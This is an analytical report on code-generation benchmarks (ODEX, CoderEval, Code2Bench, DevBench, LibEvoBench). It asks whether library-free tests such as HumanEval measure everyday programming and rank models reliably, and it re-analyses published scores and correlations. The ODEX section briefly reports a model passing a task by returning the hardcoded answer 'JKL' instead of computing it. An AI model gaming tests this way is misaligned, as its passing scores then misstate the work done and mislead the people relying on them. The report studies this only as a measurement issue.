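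Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues (2026) based *DevBench* on a much larger set of usage data, collected automatically from more than one billion code completions. The data included whether developers accepted, edited or rejected each suggestion. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not put this code in the benchmark. Instead, they studied a sample of it to find common difficulties, defined six categories of task, and had language models write new problems in each. After human review, the benchmark had 1,800 problems in six programming languages.

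One of the six categories is "API usage", which tests specialised library functions. In one Python problem, the model must supply the line that fetches a web page with Tornado, a third-party library for network programming. The category makes up a sixth of the problems because the designers made all six equal in size, so its share doesn't measure how often developers' requests involve libraries. Problems in the other categories can use libraries too, and "API usage" also includes the standard library.

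The instructions for generating *DevBench*'s C++ problems show how much the mix of libraries depends on the benchmark's designers. One version specified rare APIs and mostly listed third-party libraries, such as OpenSSL for encryption and Qt for graphical interfaces. In the revised version, nearly all the listed topics come from the C++ standard library. Both versions drew on the same billion completions, so the telemetry cannot have determined how many problems use third-party libraries. *DevBench* is useful evidence that API use is a common difficulty for people who use code completion, but it doesn't show how common that difficulty is.

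### How much a standalone test leaves out

About half of a small sample of gists relied on a third-party library, and at least a quarter of the agents' Python pull requests imported one. These figures don't give a single share of practical tasks that need such libraries, but they are high enough that, for Python at least, excluding the libraries is not a minor omission. A HumanEval score therefore has poor content validity as a measure of everyday Python programming.

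The two counts of functions support the same conclusion, but mostly for a different reason. Li and colleagues classed 26.2% of functions as standalone, including those that call public libraries, so functions like those in HumanEval can make up at most 26.2% of the functions they counted. Most of the others use their own project's code. Adding NumPy problems to HumanEval would fill one gap, but the whole benchmark would still be standalone by Li and colleagues' definition.

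Leaving out libraries can also make the remaining problems less realistic. The engineers who reviewed *RealisticCodeBench* rejected a problem that asked for a custom logging class, because developers normally use an existing logging framework. The same objection applies to a problem that asks for a standard deviation function written from scratch when `statistics` or NumPy is available. Such problems can still test a model's command of the language, but they don't represent the code developers need well.

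Excluding libraries is not a flaw in a benchmark that claims only to measure how well a model writes short functions in plain Python. Writing such functions is a real part of programming, and 14 of the 30 gists needed no third-party package. But the coverage of standalone tests does not support Brahman and Mahoor's broader claim about real-world relevance.

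## Do models do worse when a task needs a library?

A benchmark that excludes libraries leaves out much everyday Python work, but its scores could still be a fair guide to that work if models solved library tasks just as often. Comparing HumanEval with a separate library benchmark can't show whether they do, because the two also differ in who wrote the problems, how clear the descriptions are and how strict the tests are. Comparing tasks with and without libraries inside the same benchmark is fairer. Most such comparisons since 2022 have found lower scores on tasks that need an import, but the most recent one found slightly higher scores.

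### The gap in ODEX

ODEX has 505 problems that need an import and 440 that don't, all based on Stack Overflow questions. One problem without an import is to convert the hex string `4a4b4c` to ordinary text, which Python's built-in features can do. One problem with an import is to find the matches of a pattern in the string `(zyx)bc`. The reference solution calls `re.findall`, which returns every match. One model called `re.match`, which checks only the start of the string, and failed.

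*Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* reports results for three versions of Codex. *StarCoder* (2023) adds results for two later models, StarCoderBase and a version of it with extra training on Python, called StarCoder. The table shows pass@1 on the English problems.

| Model | No import | Any import | Gap in points | Second score as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
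| code-cushman-001 | 40.2% | 24.4% | 15.8 | 61% |
| code-davinci-001 | 41.0% | 26.9% | 14.1 | 66% |
| code-davinci-002 | 57.8% | 37.5% | 20.2 | 65% |
| StarCoderBase | 53.0% | 40.7% | 12.3 | 77% |
| StarCoder | 53.1% | 37.0% | 16.1 | 70% |

The StarCoder team tested six models on problems in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. In all four languages, every model scored lower on problems that needed an import. These models are long out of date, so the size of the gap is now mostly of historical interest.

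Whether better models were closing the gap between problems with and without imports depends on how one measures it. The gap grew from 14 points with the older davinci model to 20 with the newer one, and ODEX concluded that the usual ways of improving models might not help with library problems. But both scores rose by about 40%, so the newer model improved by about the same proportion on both groups. ODEX also described a larger version of another model, CodeGen, as catching up on library problems because its gap in English shrank by 6.3 points, but most of that came from a 4.1-point fall on problems without imports.

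The StarCoder team made a similar claim, that its two models "generally exhibit smaller gaps" and had therefore learned more general skills with libraries. On the English problems, StarCoderBase does have a smaller gap. StarCoder's gap of 16.1 points is no smaller than those of the two older Codex models, although it is proportionally smaller. The two groups contain only 230 and 209 English problems, so a difference of a few points between gaps means little.

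A more basic difficulty is that the two groups contain different problems, and one group may be harder for reasons unrelated to libraries. For code-davinci-002, the gap between the groups ranged from 4 points in Spanish to 39 in Japanese. The problems also differ between languages, which probably explains much of that range. Unclear requests lower scores too. When the ODEX team added one test case to each English prompt, code-davinci-002's overall score rose from 47% to 63%. That 16-point gain is not much smaller than the model's 20-point library gap.

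On some problems without imports, models could also pass by returning the answer without computing it. For the hex string, one model skipped the decoding and returned the answer, `JKL`, which passed. The ODEX team found that this happened often on simple requests such as basic string manipulation.

Still, libraries caused at least some of the failures. The ODEX team read code-davinci-002's answers to 60 randomly chosen problems. Of the 26 failed problems that needed an import, 16 had answers that didn't use a required library and 9 had answers that called the wrong function. Only 4 involved trouble with multi-step logic, compared with 7 of the 22 failed problems that needed no import.

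### Standard modules and installed packages

ODEX counts any import as library use, so it groups a problem that uses Python's own `re` module with one that uses NumPy. A standalone benchmark such as HumanEval could include the `re` problem, so the ODEX gap does not exactly match the gap between standalone functions and library tasks.

Yu and colleagues published separate scores for the two in *CoderEval*. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two much smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. The table shows pass@1 for Python at four of the benchmark's six levels. The numbers of problems are inferred from the published percentages.

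| What the function needs | Problems | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in features only | 35 | 22.57% | 23.71% | 52.29% |
| Standard library | 28 | 12.50% | 14.29% | 15.36% |
| Public library | 21 | 4.76% | 13.33% | 21.43% |
| Code in the same class | 55 | 5.82% | 7.82% | 8.73% |

ChatGPT scored 6 points higher with public libraries than with the standard library. It should have scored lower if third-party packages were the main obstacle, but the samples are too small to show which is harder. Ten attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of problems matters much more than the number of attempts. If we cautiously assume that the attempts at each problem either all succeed or all fail, the 6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. The 37-point drop from built-in features to the standard library has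 a margin of about 21 points, so it is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

(The same table gives ChatGPT a pass@10 of 82.86% on the built-in problems. That conflicts with the combined figure for standalone functions, which implies 62.86%, so pass@1 is safer to use here.)

Even if scores really drop, importing a module may not be the cause. Yu and colleagues describe the standalone functions in their benchmark as mostly simple and practical, such as converting an integer to a string, so problems that need only built-in features may just be easier. In Java, however, ChatGPT scored higher on problems that need the standard library (71.60%) than on those that need only built-in features (61.82%). It scored zero on problems that need Java's public libraries, but there can have been at most six of these.

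The very low scores on class-level functions are partly due to missing context. Yu and colleagues gave the models each function's name, parameters and description, but not the surrounding code, so a model that needed to call another method of the same class had to guess that method's name. NumPy's function names, by contrast, are public and appear in a great deal of training data. The low class-level scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform in an editor that shows it the whole file.

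ODEX allows a larger comparison of standard and third-party libraries because it reports code-davinci-002's score for each library. Weighted by the number of problems, those scores average about 61% with no import, 36% with standard modules and 31% with third-party packages. A problem that uses two libraries counts twice, and the 5-point difference between standard and third-party libraries could be chance in groups of this size. Most of the drop therefore seems to be between problems with no import and problems with any import. If so, a standalone test with many standard-library problems would capture more of the difficulty than one that mostly uses built-in features.

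The averages also hide large differences between libraries. Code-davinci-002 solved 62% of the problems that used the standard `random` module, about the same share as for problems with no import. It solved only 9% of the problems that used matplotlib, a third-party library for drawing charts.

### Longer programs and more libraries

In *CODEBENCHGEN*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) made Exec-CSN, a benchmark with far more library tasks. They took functions from 367 GitHub projects and had GPT-4 adapt each one to run in isolation, for example by replacing a call to an online service with a simulated one. GPT-4 then wrote tests and repaired the code until it passed them. Exec-CSN has 1,931 problems and covers 118 standard modules and 175 external libraries.

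GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the best proprietary and open models that Xie and colleagues tested, solved 37% and 34% of the problems on the first attempt. Both scored lower on problems that imported a library, especially an external one. This agrees with the ODEX result and covers a much wider range of code.

But both models also scored lower when the solution was longer or contained more function calls, and Xie and colleagues examined each of these factors separately. Code that uses external libraries may well be longer and make more calls, so part of the apparent library effect could be due to length. Separating the two effects would require comparing problems whose solutions are similar in length, with and without libraries.

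Xie and colleagues also gave 64 of the problems to computer science graduate students, who could search the web but not use AI models. The students solved 34% on their first submission, compared with 41% for GPT-4. After seeing test results and revising their code, the students solved 81%, while GPT-4 reached 58% after up to four revisions. The students used outside resources on half the problems, for instance to look up unfamiliar libraries.

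Under pass@1, a model can't revise its code or consult documentation, so it may score low on library tasks partly because it gets details wrong that it could have looked up.

### Sorting functions automatically

The most recent comparison comes from *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which builds a benchmark from functions in active GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. The September 2025 version uses only code added after the tested models' training data ended, so that the models would not already have seen the answers.

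The researchers' software sorts functions by their unresolved references. These are names that a function uses but that neither the function itself nor the core language defines. The three versions of `spread` from the start of this report show how the rule works:

- The plain version uses only `sum` and `len`, which are built in. It has no unresolved references, so it counts as self-contained.
- The second version refers to `statistics`, a standard module. Since that is on the list of allowed libraries, the function counts as "weakly self-contained".
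- The NumPy version refers to `np`. NumPy is also on the list, so this version goes into the same group as the second.

The software discards any function with an unresolved reference, such as a call to a helper elsewhere in the project, unless the reference leads to an allowed library. Of about 1.17 million Python functions, about 40,000 passed this step. Further filters removed functions that were trivial, hard to test or very complex, which left 217 self-contained tasks and 194 library tasks.

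The tests are much more thorough than HumanEval's. For each task, the software generates about 500 inputs, including edge cases such as empty lists and zeros. The model's function must return the same result as the original function on every input. Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if its inputs triggered every branch of the original function, including both outcomes of each `if`.

They tested ten models, with one answer per task. The table shows five of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

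| Model | Self-contained tasks | Library tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% (33.6–46.5) | 38.7% (32.0–45.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% (30.9–44.2) | 36.6% (29.4–43.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% (28.4–40.4) | 37.6% (31.4–44.3) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30.4% (24.4–36.9) | 38.7% (32.5–45.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% (19.3–31.4) | 34.0% (27.8–40.7) |
| Average of all ten | 29.6% | 33.2% |

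Zhang and colleagues conclude that models excel at applying APIs and struggle to write algorithms, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The best models failed 61% of the library tasks. The average difference between the two kinds of task is less than 4 points, and the two intervals overlap for all ten models. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but even the largest gap, Qwen3-8B's 8.9 points, has a margin of error of about 8.8. Eight of the ten models did better on the library tasks, but they all attempted the same tasks, so a slightly easy set of library problems would have raised all their library scores. The two highest scorers on self-contained tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did slightly worse with libraries.

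The library tasks do look easier in one important way, because their solutions average fewer than two decisions, compared with about four for the self-contained tasks. These figures come from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. It averages 2.6 for the library tasks and 5.3 for the self-contained tasks, although the solutions are similar in length, at 18.3 and 20.6 lines. Since a mistake in any branch can fail the whole task, the difference in decisions alone could explain a 4-point difference in scores. It could even hide a real library penalty, because the library tasks might have been harder than the self-contained ones if they had contained as many decisions.

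The filters may also have made the library group easier. Code that depends on a website, a database or another external system is hard to test with random inputs, so the filters probably removed much of it. The remaining tasks include a lot of text processing with `re` and `json`, as well as numerical work with NumPy and pandas.

The prompts for the two groups also differ. Library prompts name the libraries to use and describe data in Python's own types, while prompts for self-contained tasks are meant to use general descriptions that would suit any programming language. One published library task supplies the line that imports `Counter`, a counting tool from the standard `collections` module, and this line shows which tool the original programmer chose.

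A model can use `Counter` correctly and still fail that task, which is to calculate the proportion of n-grams (sequences of n words) that appear more than once in a text. For the text "a a b" and sequences of one word, the reference solution counts one repeated word, divides by three total words and returns 1/3. But a reader of the description could reasonably answer 2/3, because "a" makes up two of the three words, or 1/2, because "a" is one of two distinct words. Either answer would count as a failure on a library task, even though the error came from the ambiguous description and not from the use of the library.

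### Crashes instead of wrong answers

The kinds of failure differ more clearly than the average scores do. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common failure on the self-contained tasks was a function that ran but gave the wrong result on every test. On the library tasks, this failure no longer stood out, and crashes became a main obstacle. This makes sense because Python stops with an error if code calls a function that doesn't exist or passes an argument that the function doesn't accept. Two models with the same scores on both groups of tasks may therefore need different kinds of help. A developer can find many crashes by running the code once, but has to know the correct result to notice a wrong one.

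Near misses, meaning answers that passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them, were also less common with libraries. On average, they made up 4.6% of answers to library tasks, compared with 6.9% of answers to self-contained tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of an API call is often either right or wrong, which leaves less room for almost correct logic. The lower number of branches could have the same effect.

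One near miss shows how hard it can be to tell what a library task measures. The task was a calculation from numerical analysis, and the original function used NumPy to process whole arrays at once. Nearly all of the ten models wrote ordinary Python loops instead. DeepSeek-V3's version passed 494 of the 500 tests and failed the other six because it did the operations in a different order, which caused tiny rounding differences. In one case, the two answers differed in the last few digits of a number around one hundred-millionth.

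Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that models write textbook code and lack engineering knowledge. The loops are probably slower than the NumPy version, which matters on large arrays. But the tests measured neither speed nor the use of NumPy. The models' code failed because of differences that Zhang and colleagues call insignificant in many contexts. With a slightly looser tolerance, it would have passed even though it hardly used NumPy.

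### Why a gap doesn't make a test invalid

Other differences between tasks can change a score this much too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% on HumanEval but 40.1% on Code2Bench's self-contained tasks, a drop of 57 points, although neither set needs third-party libraries. The Code2Bench functions are longer, have more branches and are checked with far more tests, and the model could not have memorised them. Its score on the library tasks was another 1.4 points lower. A high HumanEval score would therefore be a poor estimate of success on real functions even if none of them used libraries.

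A test that is easier on average can still be valid for choosing between models, because only their order matters for that choice. In Code2Bench, models that score higher on standalone problems generally score higher on problems that need libraries too. Equal averages wouldn't guarantee the same order, because the model that was best at standalone problems might be the worst with libraries.

A gap is a bigger problem for a company that wants to know how often generated code will work. The company could subtract the gap if it were stable, but the ODEX results show that doing so can produce large errors. Code-davinci-002's average gap across all four languages was about 25 points. Subtracting that from its 61% on problems without imports gives an estimate of 36% for any library, which is far too low for `random` and far too high for matplotlib.

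## Does the ranking of models stay the same when libraries are added?

A test without libraries can still rank models correctly if the models that are better at plain Python also tend to be better with libraries. This is plausible, since a larger model trained on more code should be better at both. Published comparisons suggest that the two rankings roughly agree when models differ a lot in ability. Among models of similar ability, the order changes often enough that a ranking without libraries is a weak guide to the ranking with them.

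The usual check is to test the same models on both kinds of task and correlate the scores. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Pearson's correlation, r, also takes account of the size of the gaps:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are one model's scores on the two tests, x̄ and ȳ are the average scores over all the models, and Σ is the sum over the models. The result is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship.

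### Ten models on Code2Bench

The ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Code2Bench allow such a comparison, although some of the library tasks need only standard modules.

| Model | Self-contained | Rank | Library | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 1 | 38.7% | 1= |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 2 | 36.6% | 4= |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.6% | 3 | 36.6% | 4= |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 4 | 37.6% | 3 |
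| Qwen3-32B | 31.3% | 5 | 34.5% | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30.4% | 6 | 38.7% | 1= |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.8% | 7 | 32.5% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 8 | 34.0% | 7 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 22.6% | 9 | 26.3% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3% | 10 | 16.5% | 10 |

The correlations below are new calculations from these published scores.

| Models included | Pearson r | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
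| All ten | 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Without the smallest | 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Without the two smallest | 0.74 | 0.06 to 0.95 | 0.60 |

Much of the 0.89 correlation between scores on self-contained and library tasks comes from one model, Qwen3-1.7B. It scores 15.3 points below average on the self-contained tasks and 16.7 points below average on the library tasks. The product of those two numbers is 256, which is 59% of the numerator in the correlation formula. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a very small model doing badly on both kinds of task, as expected, so it supports standalone tests less strongly than 0.89 suggests.

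Correlations usually fall when the weakest models are left out, an effect called range restriction. The remaining models' scores are closer together, but the random error in each score stays about the same size, so error makes up more of the differences. The library scores of the top eight models span only 6.2 points, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Because the models attempted the same tasks, some of that error affects them all alike and doesn't change their order, but the rest can easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

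With eight models, the data are consistent with almost anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because calculating them this way assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger population. Four of the original ten belong to the Qwen3 family.

Someone choosing between two models may find the number of pairs that keep their order easier to interpret. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, 36 have the same order on both kinds of task, seven have the opposite order, and two tie on the library tasks. Four of the seven reversals involve Mistral Small 3.1, which is sixth on the self-contained tasks and ties with Claude Sonnet 4 for first on the library tasks.

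Claude solved 87 of the 217 self-contained problems and Mistral solved 66, but each solved 75 of the 194 library problems. Someone who chose a model by the self-contained ranking would have passed over Mistral, which did just as well with libraries. The gap between the two models shrank by 9.7 percentage points, but this could be partly luck, since the margin of error on that change is about 13 points if the four scores are independent.

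### What a shared cause does to a correlation

Among the four Qwen3 models, both scores rise with model size. From smallest to largest, the models score 14.3%, 25.1%, 31.3% and 34.6% on the self-contained tasks, and 16.5%, 34.0%, 34.5% and 36.6% on the library tasks. Larger models do better on most tests, so size would produce a correlation between the two scores even if skill at plain Python contributed nothing to skill with libraries.

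Code2Bench also has self-contained Java tasks, which provide a rough check on whether the correlation between the two Python sets is specific to Python. If it were, Java scores should predict the Python library scores less well than self-contained Python scores do. Across the ten models, the correlation with Python library scores is 0.96 for Java and 0.89 for self-contained Python. Without the two smallest models, the correlation is lower for Java, at 0.57 compared with 0.74. Neither difference means much with so few models, so these results don't suggest that the correlation is specific to Python.

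Studies of many benchmarks at once also find that models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. These studies often use factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method and found that one dimension explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, including HumanEval. Two earlier studies, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73.

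A standalone test can still be useful for ranking models even if a shared cause affects their scores with and without libraries. A company choosing between a tiny model and a very large one doesn't need to know why the large one is better at everything. The ranking is less reliable when the models are of similar size and quality, because the shared cause no longer separates them. The remaining differences come mostly from each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, plus chance.

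DevBench offers some evidence that skill with APIs is one of those particular strengths. Golnari and colleagues tested nine models in six languages and correlated the category scores across all 54 model-language pairs. API usage correlated at only 0.16 with "code purpose understanding", which tests whether a model can infer business rules from surrounding code, and at 0.17 with pattern matching. Code purpose understanding and pattern matching correlated with each other at 0.74.

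These figures mix differences between models with differences between languages. If the API problems were harder in one language and the pattern problems in another, the correlation would fall even if the models kept the same order throughout. Averaging each model's scores over the six languages first raises the rank correlations across the nine models to 0.38 for code purpose and 0.78 for pattern matching (also new calculations). The pattern-matching result gives little reason to think that API skill is separate.

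In the code-purpose category, Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.9% and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 16.3%, but on API usage GPT-5.4 Mini was slightly ahead, by 32.7% to 30.6%. Each category has 300 problems, so chance cannot explain the loss of a 34-point lead. The Python examples that Golnari and colleagues list for API usage are standard modules such as `csv` and `inspect`, so a benchmark could detect at least some of this difference without installing any third-party libraries.

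### Tests without libraries also disagree with each other

A change in ranking when libraries are added may not be due to the libraries, because models' scores on two benchmarks can differ even when neither uses them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on easy problems from recent programming contests with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and found a correlation of 0.72. That is lower than the 0.89 for Code2Bench, although the two studies used different models.

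Closed commercial models scored about the same on both tests, as did base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. But many open models with extra training did well only on HumanEval+. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% there and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that such models had overfitted, meaning that their extra training helped with problems like HumanEval's but not with other kinds. The models are now old, but a developer could still train a new one too narrowly.

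Libraries also did not cause Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 97% on HumanEval to 40.1% on Code2Bench's self-contained tasks. Several other differences between the tests probably contributed.

HumanEval's problems have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training, while Code2Bench's were new to the models. This difference can have a large effect on scores. In LiveCodeBench, a DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the problems published on the contest site LeetCode in May 2023, but almost none of those from September. Jain and colleagues attribute the fall to older problems in the training data. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop, so we can't assume that Claude Sonnet 4's HumanEval score is mostly due to memorization.

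Stricter tests may explain part of the gap. Nearly 9% of Claude's self-contained answers failed, but on at most 2% of the tests. Counting those as correct would raise its score to about 49%, leaving most of the gap. Weak tests can also miss larger errors. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would pass eight randomly chosen tests 43% of the time, though HumanEval's developers chose their tests by hand. However, Zhang and colleagues describe their comparison set as EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+, so the 97% may already reflect stricter tests.

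HumanEval's functions are about a third as long as Code2Bench's self-contained ones, and their average cyclomatic complexity, 2.8, is roughly half as high. But Code2Bench's library tasks have slightly less branching than HumanEval's problems, and Claude solved only 38.7% of them, so branching can't be the whole explanation. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that models failed more often on complex code in LiveCodeBench, but found no clear relationship in HumanEval or MBPP. That may also be due to range restriction, since those two benchmarks contain little complex code.

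A language model wrote Code2Bench's task descriptions from the original functions and was instructed to leave out implementation details. When a description is unclear about what the code should do, as in the n-gram task, a competent programmer could also fail. Giving the same descriptions to skilled programmers would show how often this happens.

The published data don't allow anyone to divide the 57 points among these causes.

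### When the scores reach the ceiling

A model that scores 97% on HumanEval has failed about five of its 164 problems, and one that scores 95% has failed about eight. The margin of error on the higher score is roughly 2.6 points. A difference of three problems is too small to show which model is better, especially since any of them might have an ambiguous description or a faulty test. This is an extreme form of range restriction, because even if the best models differ greatly in ability, the test has no harder problems on which the difference could appear.

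*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, dates this saturation to 2024–2025, when scores on HumanEval and MBPP reached about 95%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks partly on how well they separate models, also concludes that HumanEval and MBPP no longer do this effectively.

Saturation may help explain a result in Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026). *Before They Can Solve* tested which benchmarks, run on ten open base models, predicted how those models would rank on SWE-bench Verified after further training as coding agents. HumanEval's rank correlation with the later results was −0.39, so models that scored higher on it tended to rank slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.83 for RepoBench, a code-completion test that draws on other files in a project.

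With ten models, the 95% interval for HumanEval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.3. It is safe to conclude that HumanEval scores were of little use for predicting the later order, but not that a high score is a bad sign. HumanEval and RepoBench were also the lowest and highest of the benchmarks compared, so looking only at those two exaggerates how much the benchmarks differ. The companies' later training may also have changed the order. Even so, a laboratory that used HumanEval to decide which of these base models to develop would have chosen badly.

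Realistic tests also saturate. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. *Vibe Coding* reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 95.0% to 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and by 80.0% to 69.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The gap is 6.4 points on Verified and 10.8 points on Pro, where both scores are further from 100%.

Results from realistic tests don't always agree either. Scores on *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which tests edits that users request to existing code, had a correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench scores across 17 models. The confidence interval is again wide, from about −0.2 to 0.7.

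### From general problems to application domains

A more direct test is whether the top model on a standalone benchmark also leads in fields that rely on particular frameworks. *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DomainCodeBench, which is built from real projects in 12 application domains, including web development, data analysis and robotics. It has 200 tasks per domain, chosen to exclude general-purpose code such as standard algorithms.

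GPT-4 had by far the highest HumanEval score of the ten models tested, 83.5%, but it led in only two of the twelve domains, games and mobile apps. DeepSeekCoder-33B, which scored 50.6% on HumanEval, led in the other ten. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B both scored 45.1% on HumanEval, but DeepSeekCoder-6.7B was well ahead in blockchain and mobile development, and StarCoder2-15B was slightly ahead in games and deep learning.

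Ranking the models by their average score over the 12 domains gives an order that has a rank correlation of about 0.88 with HumanEval's. HumanEval separated the stronger models from the weaker ones quite well, and its main error was in which model it ranked first. Zheng and colleagues' term "performance decoupling" is therefore too strong for the ranking as a whole.

Zheng and colleagues did not execute the code, because running 2,400 tasks in 15 languages would have taken a lot of resources. They used CodeBLEU instead, which scores an answer by its resemblance to the original programmer's code. GPT-4 may therefore have written working code and lost points only because its style was different.

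### From functions to whole repositories

*POLYCODEEVAL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does run the code. It draws tasks of different sizes from each of 58 open-source projects in five languages, ranging from writing one missing function to building the whole repository from a description. Even the smallest tasks count as repository tasks in this report, because the function has to work inside its project. The benchmark can therefore show whether rankings change with task size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of libraries.

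The table shows the share of tasks on which the code passed every test. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and ChatDev is a research system that can run either company's model.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One function, model alone | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| One file, model alone | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| One file, Codex or Claude Code | 76.7% | 56.7% |
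| Whole repository, Codex or Claude Code | 20.7% | 22.4% |
| Whole repository, ChatDev | 12.1% | 17.2% |

GPT-5.4 leads on functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads on whole repositories by 13 projects to 12 with the companies' own agents and 10 to 7 with ChatDev. Neither repository lead is large enough to establish an order, so these results don't show that the ranking reverses. The file results depend more on the agent than on the size of the task. Claude Code produced nothing that could be tested on 20 of the 150 files, sometimes because it ran out of time.

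GPT-5.4's lead is much larger on functions, at about 195 of 2,324, but it depends on the mix of languages. Its lead in C++ alone is also about 195 functions, and its advantage in Python roughly cancels its deficits in Go and JavaScript. C++ accounts for 36% of the functions but only 11 of the 58 repositories, so the ranking could change between functions and repositories even if each model were equally good at both.

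The ranking also changes when the models get more help with the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored best on functions when the models worked alone, with 50.7%. With RepoCoder, a tool that finds related code in the project and adds it to the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 71.7% and DeepSeek 65.9%. In Go, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 7 points without the tool and lost by almost 18 with it. A team that plans to use such a tool should compare models with the tool switched on, whether or not its code uses third-party libraries.

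## What library mistakes does a standard-library test miss?

Models can make mistakes with third-party libraries that a test without those libraries would rarely or never reveal. They can call a function that no longer exists, write code for the wrong version of a library, invent a package, or choose a version with known security flaws. Some of these mistakes stop a program as soon as it runs, so a developer or coding agent can often fix them quickly, but others leave a program that works and passes its tests.

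### Functions that have moved or changed

A model learns a library from code written over many years, so it may have seen an old way of doing something far more often than the current one. For example, SciPy, a library for scientific computing, once offered a `histogram` function that programmers now import from NumPy:

```python
from scipy import histogram   # fails in current versions of SciPy
from numpy import histogram   # works
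```

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated the parts of each API that stayed the same in every version from those that developers added, removed or altered. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's parameters. In the main tests, they could not look anything up or run any code. The table shows average scores for five models.

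| Model | Unchanged APIs | Changed APIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63.3% | 54.7% |

The gap is wider for newer releases, even for GPT-5.5, whose training data ended after all of them came out. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to people having written less code for recent versions. That is plausible, but the two columns also cover different functions, and the changed ones may be more obscure. The marking is also strict, because a model has to name the function the original programmer used, and another function that does the same job counts as wrong.

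About 1% or less of GPT-5.5's answers called functions from another version of the library, partly because models tend to use common functions that work in most versions. Errors with parameters were more common. When GPT-5.5 listed all the parameters of functions whose signatures had changed, 4% to 6% of its answers belonged to another version. This fell to about 2% when it wrote calls inside real code, since most calls need only a few parameters. Testing a model's memory of parameters therefore overstates how often this mistake would appear in a program.

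### Code for the wrong version

Many projects stay on old versions of their libraries because upgrading can break other code. A model working on such a project has to write for the installed version, which may not be the latest or the most familiar one. LangChain, a framework for building applications on top of language models, shows how little has to change for this to go wrong:

```python
# Older versions
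from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader

# Newer versions
from langchain_community.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader
```

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues examined 100 programs that models including DeepSeek and Mistral had written for LangChain and similar frameworks. In 81 of them, at least one import pointed to the wrong place, often one that had been correct in an earlier version of the framework.

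At least one import error appeared in 84 of the programs, but this figure is probably much too high for libraries in general because these frameworks change unusually fast. Also, 90 of the 228 errors were imports the model had forgotten or didn't need. Forgotten imports are not specific to third-party libraries, and a standalone test can catch them, because a function that uses `math` without importing it crashes.

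Telling a model which library version to use hardly helps. Cipollone and colleagues added the version number to PyTorch prompts for three models, and the models' scores on changed functions moved by −0.1 to 1.6 points. Even when the models could reason at length before answering, the gains were only 1.7 to 2.8 points. The models seem to lack the detailed knowledge of each version that they would need to make use of the number.

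### Invented packages and functions

Models sometimes produce a name that sounds right but has never existed. One program in the study by Majdoub and colleagues contained this line:

```python
from openai import OpenAIGym   # no such class
```

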